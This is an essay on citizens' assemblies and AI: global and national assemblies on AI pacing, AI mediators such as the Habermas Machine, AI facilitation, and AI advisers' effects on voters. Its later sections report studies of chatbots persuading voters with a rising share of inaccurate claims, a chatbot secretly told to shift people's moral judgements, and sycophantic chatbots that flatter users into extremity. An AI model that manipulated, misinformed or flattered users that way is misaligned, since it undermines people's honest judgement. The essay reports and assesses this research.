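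Participants discussed skills, computing infrastructure, health data and how the public should scrutinise AI. They wanted the law to require a public benefit before any private company could use Scottish health service data. They also wanted clearer rules on who is legally responsible if a clinical decision informed by AI harms a patient. The university passed these recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments in a report, which also recommended that the UK government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. The university did not report that either government had acted on any of these recommendations.

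In early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government convened 60 people chosen by lot. They met over three weekends to advise on how the Union should approach AI, and their conclusions were meant to inform the Union's priorities for the following five years. But governments and the European Parliament had already agreed on the main law, the AI Act, in December 2023, so the panel could hope to influence later policy but not the Act.

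AI companies have run exercises too. Landemore recounts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that Anthropic helped collect principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans, OpenAI paid ten teams to try out ways of consulting the public, and Meta held online discussions in many countries.

### Who should set the pace?

Hélène Landemore, who defends the judgement of large and varied groups, now wants an assembly to help decide how fast AI develops. She and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, make the proposal in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). The proposal starts from statements that several heads of AI companies made that September in favour of slowing the most advanced systems. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies cannot simply agree to do so, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down would hand the lead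 to the other. American companies and officials then use the race with China as their main argument against regulation at home.

Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but will settle for the hare if he doubts the others will stay.

Suppose, for illustration, that each country gets 4 if both slow down, 3 if it races, and 0 if it slows down while the other races. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it should slow down only if *p* is above three-quarters. It therefore needs good evidence that its rival is also slowing down, but nobody has to force it.

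Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access to their systems, which could help with verification. But the companies would engage the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, which would hardly reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

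The argument depends on both governments preferring a shared slowdown to winning. If winning the race alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a country would do better to race even if it were certain its rival would slow down, and reassurance would be useless. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he means it, the American government may not see the situation as a stag hunt.

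Independence from governments is also hard to achieve. A hundred people drawn from the whole world would include about 17 from China and four from the United States. Americans might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely, and might not trust a body with so few American members. Members chosen by lot also could not check what a company's computers were doing, so they would depend on the evaluators for facts. They could still judge whether the thresholds were acceptable, because that is a question of values.

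Patel and Wilson (2025) had already suggested a global citizens' assembly to counter national rivalry over AI in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* They noted that people were then setting up a global assembly that would start with climate change. In September 2026 the campaign Citizens' Track on AI was still designing a toolkit for local assemblies that it hopes will feed into international negotiations.

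**The case for a national body.** In the earlier essay, Landemore says that only public authorities can provide official standing, public funding and a commitment to act on the results. The Irish experience supports her, since even a popular recommendation had no effect unless the governing majority took it up. A global assembly would have no governing majority to persuade. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that a national assembly could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there may be little time to deliberate.

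*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a national body with leverage over AI companies. Its members, 100 randomly chosen Americans, would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would select three constitutions, documents that set out the values AI models should follow, from those submitted by companies, research groups and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. A company could ignore all three, but it would lose access to federal contracts that required one of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, would analyse the submitted constitutions and probably help prepare the training material, so the government would have a good deal of influence over what members learned.

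A national body can act only where its government has power. Irish citizens could vote to slow down the most advanced AI, but American and Chinese companies would carry on. The United States could do far more, and in five differently worded polls that Hendrix collected, between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But the administration that would have to convene an official assembly on this has rejected a slowdown, which is a good argument for Landemore and Tang's attempt to work around governments.

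### Policy questions with moral questions inside them

These bodies mostly discussed policy, but several of the policies depend on a moral judgement. The table shows what people could still dispute if they agreed on all the facts.

| Question | Where it came up | What would still be in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| How much public money should go to AI research and computing? | Switzerland, Edinburgh | Mainly how to rank it against other spending |
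| Who should pay when AI puts people out of work? | Switzerland | Whether providers owe anything to the workers their products replace |
| May AI use an author's work without permission? | Switzerland | Whether authors may refuse even when they lose nothing by it |
| May companies use patients' records? | Edinburgh | Whether a large benefit to the public can ever outweigh a patient's refusal |
| May AI decide in people's place? | Switzerland | Whether a person should decide even when AI would do it better |

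The first four questions leave plenty of room for compromise. A legislature can set a levy at 2% or 5%, or let companies use records for some purposes and not others. The last is closest to the question Ireland faced on abortion, because people could regard the answer as a matter of principle. The Swiss members summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". But the organisers compiled that part of the report from members' spontaneous remarks at the end, and the report doesn't describe a ballot on it. It also doesn't consider hard cases, such as a patient who would be more likely to survive if a machine chose the treatment.

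No assembly on AI has yet faced a question like Ireland's. In 2016 the Irish government put abortion on the agenda, and members had to vote on whether to keep a clause already in force. Campaigners on both sides had spent decades preparing their arguments, and everyone knew a referendum might follow. The Swiss members could choose their own issues and had only four days, so they had little reason to pick the ones most likely to divide them. They also had no existing rule to keep or remove, for example on the legal rights of AI systems.

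Landemore and Tang's assembly would face a question of this kind, because people who agree on the odds of a catastrophe can still disagree about whether anyone may impose that risk on others. So would Frazier's council. One candidate constitution might require a model to put human oversight above its own ethical judgement, as Anthropic's constitution does for now, and another might require it to refuse any order it considered seriously wrong. Frazier lets the council pick three constitutions, so it could choose both and leave each company to decide between them.

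## What does AI change inside an assembly?

An assembly can discuss AI, and its organisers can also use AI to run it. AI can already do much of the clerical work and some of the facilitation. There is less evidence that it helps members reach better judgements, and very little of that evidence concerns moral questions.

Sammy McKinney, who studies citizens' assemblies, has identified eleven possible uses of AI over an assembly's life, as *Agora* (2026) notes.

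| Stage | Possible uses of AI |
|---|---|
| Planning | Grouping the public's suggestions for the agenda |
| Learning | Simplifying and summarising material; suggesting questions for experts; answering members' questions |
| Discussion and decision | Facilitating; measuring the quality of discussion; playing devil's advocate; combining the results of many groups; drafting statements that most members can accept |
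| Follow-up | Explaining the results to the public |
| Every stage | Translating |

Choosing the members isn't on the list, and it doesn't need a language model, since ordinary software can draw a group that meets every quota. But quotas can leave some volunteers with almost no chance of a seat. In 2021 the computer scientist Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published a lottery method that raises the lowest chance any volunteer has as far as the quotas allow. Outsiders can check a method like that, which they could not do if a language model picked the members.

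Meeting online may do more to change who takes part. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe a platform they built at Stanford that hosted discussions among more than 30,000 people between 2018 and 2025. They expect that removing the need to travel will help carers and people in poor health join. But people who have committed less may also be less likely to turn up, and some participants have no quiet room or struggle with the software.

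### Reading, answering and translating

Members of Ireland's Assembly discussed only a sample of the more than 13,000 written submissions on abortion. A language model could sort all of them by argument. But people who write in may hold very different views from the public, as they did on New Zealand's assisted dying bill, so even a perfect summary could mislead an assembly about public opinion.

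AI summaries may not fairly represent even the people whose opinions they summarise. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this with 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Another 4,500 people rated AI summaries of these opinions, and the researchers used the ratings to train a small model to score summaries by 18 language models. The summaries tended to under-represent minority views, but that finding depends on the small model's scores, which had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's ratings. The best general-purpose language model reached about 0.20 on the same test, so organisers shouldn't rely on one chatbot to check another's summary.

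Translation is a safer use of AI, partly because its results are easier to judge. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, notes that experts know far more about evaluating a translation than about checking whether a summary of a political debate reflects all opinions. EPFL's assembly on AI drew its members from French-speaking Switzerland, and live translation could have let German speakers join the same discussions. AI translation works less well for languages with little written training material.

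Members also need quick answers to factual questions, and France's convention on the end of life had fact-checkers for this. In Ireland, where members relied heavily on one barrister's advice, an AI system could have set out several competing legal readings within minutes. It could also have invented a court case, and members voting that afternoon would have had little chance of noticing. An assembly would still need lawyers to check its answers.

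### How an AI mediator drafts a common statement

The best-known attempt to use AI in deliberation itself is the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it mostly at Google DeepMind and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree.

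Suppose five people are considering whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each spends five minutes privately writing a paragraph. One language model reads all five and drafts many possible group statements; the follow-up paper *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives 32 as an example. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how much they would agree with each draft, and ranks the drafts for that person. The system then runs a simulated election, using the five predicted rankings as ballots.

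The five people then rank the leading drafts themselves, and the winner becomes the group's provisional statement. Each person privately writes a critique of it. The system uses the critiques and the original opinions to produce revised drafts in the same way. The group ranks these, then chooses between the original winner and the revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes.

The rule for counting the predicted ballots matters because many of the drafts will be nearly identical. Suppose three of the five favour a lower voting age and two oppose it, and the system writes three almost identical drafts in favour and one against. If each ballot counted only for its top choice, the three supporters might each back a different draft, and the draft against would win with two votes. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, compares the drafts in pairs. Each draft in favour beats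 the draft against by three to two, so one of them wins. The method also gives a result when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### The 2024 experiments

Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in Britain. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six, made one member of each the mediator, and offered them a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. Members preferred the AI's statement to the person's 56% of the time. But the mediators were ordinary participants with a little training, so the result doesn't show that AI beats professional mediators. Outside readers found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the group's opinions fairly or at including the minority's view.

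The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by the gap between the percentage of members who agreed with a proposal and the percentage who disagreed. The gap grew by about eight percentage points on average, towards whichever side the group favoured. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority widens the gap by 40 points, so the average effect equals one such move in every five discussions. The gap didn't change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. Human mediators seemed to have a similar effect when their statements beat the AI's, which suggests that having a private go-between matters more than whether it is a machine.

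On average, 29% of a group's members started out in the minority. By a measure that placed each text on a scale from one side to the other, minority opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the statements revised after critiques. Still, the majority grew more often than the minority did, in 29% to 32% of the discussions compared with 20% to 26%.

Tessler and colleagues then recruited 200 people who matched the British population for a virtual assembly, which met for three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The members heard no experts, so this was closer to the discussion phase of an assembly than to a full assembly.

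These are early results. The system ran on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model now far behind the best, and no independent team appears to have published a replication. The researchers also screened out questions likely to provoke offensive remarks, so the results may not hold for the most divisive questions.

### Software as a facilitator

Stanford's platform puts people into groups of eight to 15. The software manages the queue of speakers, moves the agenda along and privately prompts people who have said little, sometimes suggesting an argument that the group has neglected. The Dallas weekend could not show whether human moderators matter, but a Finnish trial that Gelauff and colleagues describe tested this. It randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, on ordinary video calls with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar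 amounts in all three. A trial in Nepal had mostly similar results, though Gelauff and colleagues have an interest in the platform's success. Similar shifts also don't show that people understood their opponents equally well in each format.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) tested 281 online groups on a puzzle about choosing a city for a sporting event. Each member held different information, and the group had to pool it to identify the best city. Groups had either no facilitator, a single message encouraging them to share information, a human facilitator or an AI facilitator. The AI got the least active members to take part more, so the groups shared more information, but neither the human nor the AI facilitator significantly improved the final choice. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes fairer discussion will produce better answers. On a moral question, however, an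 assembly might reasonably want quiet members to speak up whether or not it changes the result.

AI can also play devil's advocate. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports an experiment in which groups discussed for ten minutes whether healthcare should use AI, while a bot added missing arguments after two, five and eight minutes. The bot broadened the discussion even when people knew it was AI. It would probably help less with abortion, because campaigners have made the main arguments for decades. One side said Ireland's Assembly lacked testimony from certain parents, which a bot can't supply.

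Few experiments use moral questions. *Beyond argumentation* reports two, with 5,000 people in total, on a chatbot that asks users to spell out the arguments supporting their position. In one, the chatbot moderated extreme views on gun restrictions related to mental health more than reflective writing did. The other extended the test to abortion, handgun rules and voter identification. Participants in these experiments reasoned with a machine, whereas a member of an assembly also has to face someone who thinks her position is monstrous.

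### Opening the discussion to thousands

Waves, a British trial run by the think tank Demos with two councils and other partners, combines a large consultation with a small panel. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes the first round, in the London borough of Camden. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or someone they loved needed care. The organisers then chose 41 of them at random, in a mix that reflected the borough, for three online sessions. The panel's ideas went back to the wider public before the 41 met again to reach conclusions. Since the 41 came from people who had chosen to answer, the panel could resemble Camden in age or background and still leave out people who ignore such invitations.

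A trained facilitator led some of the panel's discussions. In others, residents ran the conversation themselves and software prompted anyone who hadn't spoken. Some groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. In surveys after each session, 83% to 93% agreed that they had opportunities to share their views. But one resident noticed two people who "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous, and several residents found even 10 to 15 minutes without a facilitator too long. The organisers also tried rooms with sound but no video. This didn't seem to encourage people to speak, and several would have preferred to see one another. Demos thinks it is still undecided whether there is a good case for doing without human facilitators.

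Gelauff and colleagues admit that they haven't been able to reproduce online what happens over coffee and shared meals. This gap might matter most on a question such as abortion, where members need a reason to keep talking to people whose views they find offensive.

AI also can't give people more time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI can combine thousands of opinions, but people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, the average opinion was 65 words long. At that length, the first contributions of 1,000 people would total 65,000 words and take about four and a half hours to read at 240 words a minute. Nearly everyone would read the summary instead. The members of an assembly of 100 can argue with one another, but most members of an assembly of thousands would know the others only through what the AI wrote about them.

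### Agreement that hides a disagreement

Most people on both sides of the abortion debate could endorse a statement that the law should treat women with compassion and take the value of life seriously, but that statement would not help Parliament decide whether to allow abortion at 12 weeks. A system that searches for widely acceptable wording is likely to find sentences like this, because vague sentences offend fewer people.

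*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Tessler and Bakker, makes a related criticism of systems that represent people by their preferences. Such systems record that one group ranks free speech above moderating harmful content and another ranks them the reverse, but not why. A moral disagreement then looks like a difference in taste. This criticism applies less to the Habermas Machine than to a simple poll, because its first model takes people's reasons as input. But its simulated election uses only rankings, so a draft that explains the disagreement well has no advantage unless people also like it.

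The philosopher Volpe adds that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can set out a range of opinions rather than a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of an unresolved dispute.

France's convention did something like this by hand when its eight opinion groups each wrote part of the report. Software can do it too. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes methods that select several representative statements instead of one, so that minorities can be guaranteed representation. For example, if 100 people get five statements, a proportional rule would ensure that any 20 who share a view have a statement close to it. A vote would still have to settle the law, but voters could see from the statements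 what they disagreed about. Organisers could also ask members to apply a common statement to particular cases, such as a woman who is 14 weeks pregnant. If members who endorsed the statement give opposite answers, they agreed only on its wording.

### Who sets up the machine

The rule for combining members' ratings can decide which statement wins. Suppose four of five members rate statement A at nine out of ten and the fifth rates it at one, while all five rate statement B at six. A wins by 37 to 30 if the ratings are added up, but B wins by six to one if only the lowest rating counts. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that researchers tried both kinds of rule in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. It also warns that the model predicting people's rankings may be less accurate for those who don't write standard English, so their predicted ballots would be wrong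 more often.

Whoever chooses the model, its instructions and the counting rule therefore has some power over the agenda. Members may not notice, because a machine seems neutral. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suspect that people trusted the Habermas Machine partly because they misunderstood how its designers' choices shaped it (summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*). Researchers could test this by explaining those choices to half the groups and comparing the ratings.

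The instructions given to a chatbot can also affect people's morals. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who used a chatbot set up to favour moral rules over good consequences moved towards rule-based thinking, and much of the change remained when their views were measured again later. It was associated with lower support for legal abortion and assisted dying. An assembly's question-answering system could shift members' moral views in the same way without anyone intending it.

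Human organisers have this power too, as Mary Laffoy did over the speakers and the ballot paper in Ireland. The counting rule in an AI mediator is at least written down, so outsiders can examine it and argue for another. But members of the Irish assembly could challenge Laffoy directly, and they got the ballot changed. They would find it much harder to challenge a language model whose builders can't fully explain why it produced one phrase rather than another.

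### Leaving the thinking to the machine

According to DemNext's *New Paper*, McKinney, Claudia Chwalisz and two colleagues worry that the efficiencies that make AI attractive could undermine the purpose of deliberation. Members who receive a polished summary of the arguments and a draft that suits most people could skip the hard work of figuring out what they think and defending it to someone who disagrees. The resulting report would look like the product of a citizens' assembly, but losing voters would have less reason to trust it.

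*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) offers a little evidence that people defer to AI on moral questions. One participant said he agreed with the AI because it gave arguments about moral and ethical norms. But participants also complained that it lacked empathy, and those who only received its verdicts did not see it as a definitive moral authority.

The Habermas Machine partly guards against this by having people write their opinions before they see its draft, and then criticise it. In about 60% of discussions, members said their views hadn't changed, so they weren't simply adopting whatever the AI wrote. An assembly could go further and let members write the recommendations themselves, using AI only to find objections.

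### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Let members criticise a draft before the AI revises it | In an experiment with 245 people, groups preferred revisions that used their critiques |
| Tell members when AI is taking part | A bot that added arguments still broadened discussion when people knew it was AI |
| Check summaries with a judge trained on people's ratings | It beat general-purpose AI judges but matched people only moderately |
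| Prompt quiet members privately | Organisers have used it widely, but the trials tested it only together with other features |
| Start online meetings with cameras on | Demos's observations in Camden, with no comparison group |
| Show AI summaries to members so that they can correct them | Proposal |
| Publish the AI's instructions and counting rule | Proposal |
| Have staff check AI answers before members rely on them | Proposal |

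The safeguards that most directly address the power of whoever sets up the system are untested. Publishing the instructions and the counting rule would reveal only some of that power. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, the researcher Nicolás Palomo Hernández argues that a system's training data and the goal it is built to pursue also carry assumptions about what deliberation is for. Somebody also has to enforce the safeguards, and Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, thinks democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

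Organisers could borrow a safeguard from Fishkin's polls, in which experts from opposing sides check the briefing papers. Each side of a dispute could appoint a team to set up its own summariser, and both summarisers could process the same discussions. Where the two summaries differed, members would know which passages of the transcript to read for themselves.

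## What changes when every voter has an AI adviser?

The organisers of an assembly can decide how its members use AI, but in a referendum campaign each voter can privately consult any system she likes. An AI adviser is any system that informs, questions or counsels someone making a decision. Good advisers could correct misunderstandings like those New Zealand's voters had about assisted dying. But they could also change how people vote, and millions of people might use the same one.

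### Whose adviser is it?

Even an intent-aligned adviser may be working at once for the voter who asks the question, the company or ministry that runs the service, and the developer that trained the model.

Take a voter who is undecided about a bill to legalise assisted dying. Her father died slowly and in pain, and she wishes he had had the choice. Her brother is severely disabled, and she worries that he would feel he ought to choose it. She asks an AI adviser to help her decide how to vote.

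Suppose the adviser serves only the wishes she states. She first asks what the bill would have meant for her father. The adviser explains that he would probably have qualified, describes the safeguards and tells her how similar laws work abroad. All of this is true, and it leaves her leaning towards yes. If she had first asked about her brother, the same adviser would have told her why many disabled people fear such laws, and she might have leaned towards no. The adviser would have done what she asked in both cases, but her vote would have depended on which relative she mentioned first.

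A better adviser might ask her about both. To do that, it needs a reason to treat her brother as relevant when she hasn't mentioned him. Edelman and colleagues argue that nobody can find out what a person values without already having a view of what values are, because someone has to choose a few questions from the endless number that could be asked. The adviser could ask this voter whether she would want the choice for herself, or whether she would want a doctor to mention it to her brother. Both are fair questions, but they tend to lead toward different votes.

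The adviser could go further and aim for what she would want if she were calm and well informed. Economists and philosophers have tried to define such corrected preferences, for example by ignoring choices driven by addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that every such method borrows a judgement from outside the person's preferences about what counts as full information or which circumstances distort a choice. The voter's grief might be distorting her judgement, or it might have taught her something about dying that other people don't know. The adviser has to make a judgement about this whether it discounts her grief or relies on it.

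| Whose wishes the adviser follows | How it might answer her | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The voter's, as she states them | Explains how the bill would have applied to her father | Her first thought becomes her vote |
| The voter's, as they would be on reflection | Asks about her brother as well | Someone else's idea of good reflection steers her |
| The assembly's | Gives her the arguments its members heard | She misses whatever the members missed |
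| The government's | Describes the bill accurately and dwells on its safeguards | Ministers campaign for their own bill at public expense |
| The developer's | Explains the bill but declines to recommend a vote | One company's choice of facts affects millions of people |

Declining to recommend a vote is a sensible policy for an AI adviser, and Anthropic's default for Claude on contested political topics is similar. But the adviser still has to choose which facts to mention, and research on persuasion suggests that facts persuade people most. Voters may also not know whose instructions their adviser follows, since a campaign group could offer a chatbot that looks neutral.

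### How far a conversation can move a voter

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people how far they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. They compare the result with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A ten-point effect means that average agreement ended up ten points higher than in the control group, not that one voter in ten switched sides.

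Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how far conversations with 19 AI models could shift British adults' views on 707 political issues. They told the models which side to argue and collected nearly 77,000 responses. On average, conversations lasted nine minutes and moved people by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive methods would move people by 15.9 points, and those who were initially opposed by 26.5.

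Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's own moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. Giving it information about the person, such as their age and party, added less than one point. After special training for persuasiveness, a model that can run on a laptop was about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so a small campaign group could build a highly persuasive model.

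Lin, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments during real campaigns. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that two months before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

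The largest shift in opinion came on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that about 500 people discussed the measure with AI chatbots, and Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* puts the shift at roughly 10 to 14 points. Most Americans had known for years what they thought of Trump, but many had probably never considered how the law should treat psychedelics. A vote on an unfamiliar assisted dying bill may be more like the psychedelics measure, whereas Irish voters had argued about abortion for decades. Across the experiments, people who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade.

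Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. So a label identifying a chatbot as part of a campaign would not be enough to stop it from persuading voters.

### Beating the professionals

Campaigns have always employed skilled persuaders, so AI would change less if it were only as persuasive as they are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders on ten British policy issues. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The table gives effects in points on a 100-point scale.

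| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same kind of debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win a prize of up to £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This did not significantly change how persuasive they were.

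The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to about 50 words every minute and a half, roughly the debaters' pace. Normally it replied almost instantly, with messages of nearly 300 words. Under the limit, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much it can say in a short time.

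All of these experiments used paid volunteers, whereas most voters might close the chat after one message. Hackenburg and colleagues also had people talk to strangers by text, and a trusted friend or a priest might be more persuasive than a debating champion. And an ordinary AI adviser isn't trying to win an argument. But the results suggest that even an honest one could sway the voter who asked about her father by giving her thirty facts that all support one side.

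### How long it lasts, and how much of it is true

Most of the effect of AI persuasion fades. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the figure at about a third for the American election experiment. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the later study after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

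A conversation early in a campaign may therefore matter little by polling day, while one in the final week could matter a lot. But people with an adviser on their phones would consult it many times, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

More persuasive systems also tend to be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 16% of claims were inaccurate on average, and about 30% were in the most persuasive set-ups. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims themselves don't seem to persuade people, because telling a model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive. According to Waldron, Rand's explanation is that a model pushed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

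Listeners are poor at detecting inaccurate claims. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had made things up, so voters can't protect themselves just by being alert.

Advisers could still leave the public better informed than it is now. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that conversational AI increased people's political knowledge as much as their own internet searches did. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the right comparison is with existing campaign material, much of which is selective or misleading. Taiwan's voters heard that same-sex marriage would bring a flood of foreigners with HIV, and an adviser that was wrong 16% of the time would probably have informed them better.

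### Taking moral advice

An AI adviser can tell the voter whether the bill covers her brother. How much weight she should give his fears is a moral question, and people take AI's advice on those too, often without trusting it much.

*The Ethicist*, a New York Times column, advises readers on moral dilemmas. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, showed 187 people, including scholars and clergy, the column's advice alongside GPT-4's. Participants rated the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's when they had to choose.

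*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covered 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants trusted human advisers more than AI ones but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice, and they moved most when the advice appealed to moral rules instead of good consequences. On assisted dying, this could favour opponents, who can appeal to a simple rule against killing, although supporters can appeal to a rule about respecting people's choices.

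It is unclear whether people respond to the AI's reasons. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had an AI defend its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons persuaded people no more than giving no reasons, though absurd ones may have put people off. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept advice that seems good enough, which the researchers consider a bad way to treat moral advice. But in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, recommendations with reasons influenced people about as much as social pressure from other humans, while unexplained ones influenced them less. The two studies used different dilemmas and set-ups, which may explain why their results differ.

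A chatbot's influence on moral judgements can last at least two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how wrong various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly told to make strict judgements more lenient and lenient ones stricter. On average, strict ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Lenient ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings did not change for acts paired with a neutral chatbot that talked about other things, and participants found the two chatbots equally convincing.

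The sample was small, and only 26 people provided data on lenient judgements becoming stricter. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme answer often move that way anyway when asked again. Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled out this drift as the explanation, but a chatbot that sometimes pushed the other way would have been a better test. It would also help to compare AI with people. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), AI counterarguments substantially changed moral judgements, but nobody heard the same arguments from a human.

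### Advisers that agree with you

Training can make an AI sycophantic, or prone to flattering its users, without anyone intending it, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues report three experiments in which about 3,300 people discussed political topics with chatbots. People who talked to an agreeable chatbot became more extreme and more certain, while people who talked to one that challenged them became less extreme and less certain. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the challenging ones as heavily biased.

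If millions of voters consult AI advisers that agree with them, supporters and opponents of assisted dying will both become surer of their views. If the advisers instead push everyone the same way, public opinion will shift in that direction. Undecided voters are exposed to both flattery and persuasion, because an agreeable adviser will agree with whichever relative's view they mention and supply facts that help persuade them of it.

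### One adviser and 99 voters

Condorcet's jury theorem shows that the majority in a large electorate is very likely to be right on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, provided that each voter does better than chance and voters make their mistakes independently. Voters who copy the same AI adviser don't meet the second condition, because they all repeat its mistakes.

Suppose 99 voters each independently have a 60% chance of being right. The probability that at least 50 of them are right, making the majority correct, is about 98%. This is the sum of C(99, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(99−k) for every k from 50 to 99, where C(99, k) is the number of ways of picking which k voters are right. On average, about 59 voters are right, so the majority is still correct if nine fewer than that are right.

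Now suppose that 30 of them copy the answer of the same adviser, which is also right 60% of the time, so no individual becomes a worse judge. If the adviser is right, a correct majority needs only 20 correct votes from the other 69 people, which is almost certain. If it is wrong, a correct majority needs 50 from those 69, which happens only about 2% of the time. The group's chance of being right is therefore about 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 61%.

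| Voters copying the adviser | Chance that the majority is right | Chance that the adviser's side wins if everyone else is equally likely to vote either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 73% | 99% |
| 30 | 61% | over 99.9% |

A better AI adviser helps less than one might expect. If 30 voters copy one that is right 80% of the time, each of them becomes more accurate, but the group becomes less accurate because its majority is now right only about 80% of the time. The adviser would have to be right about 98% of the time to avoid making the group worse.

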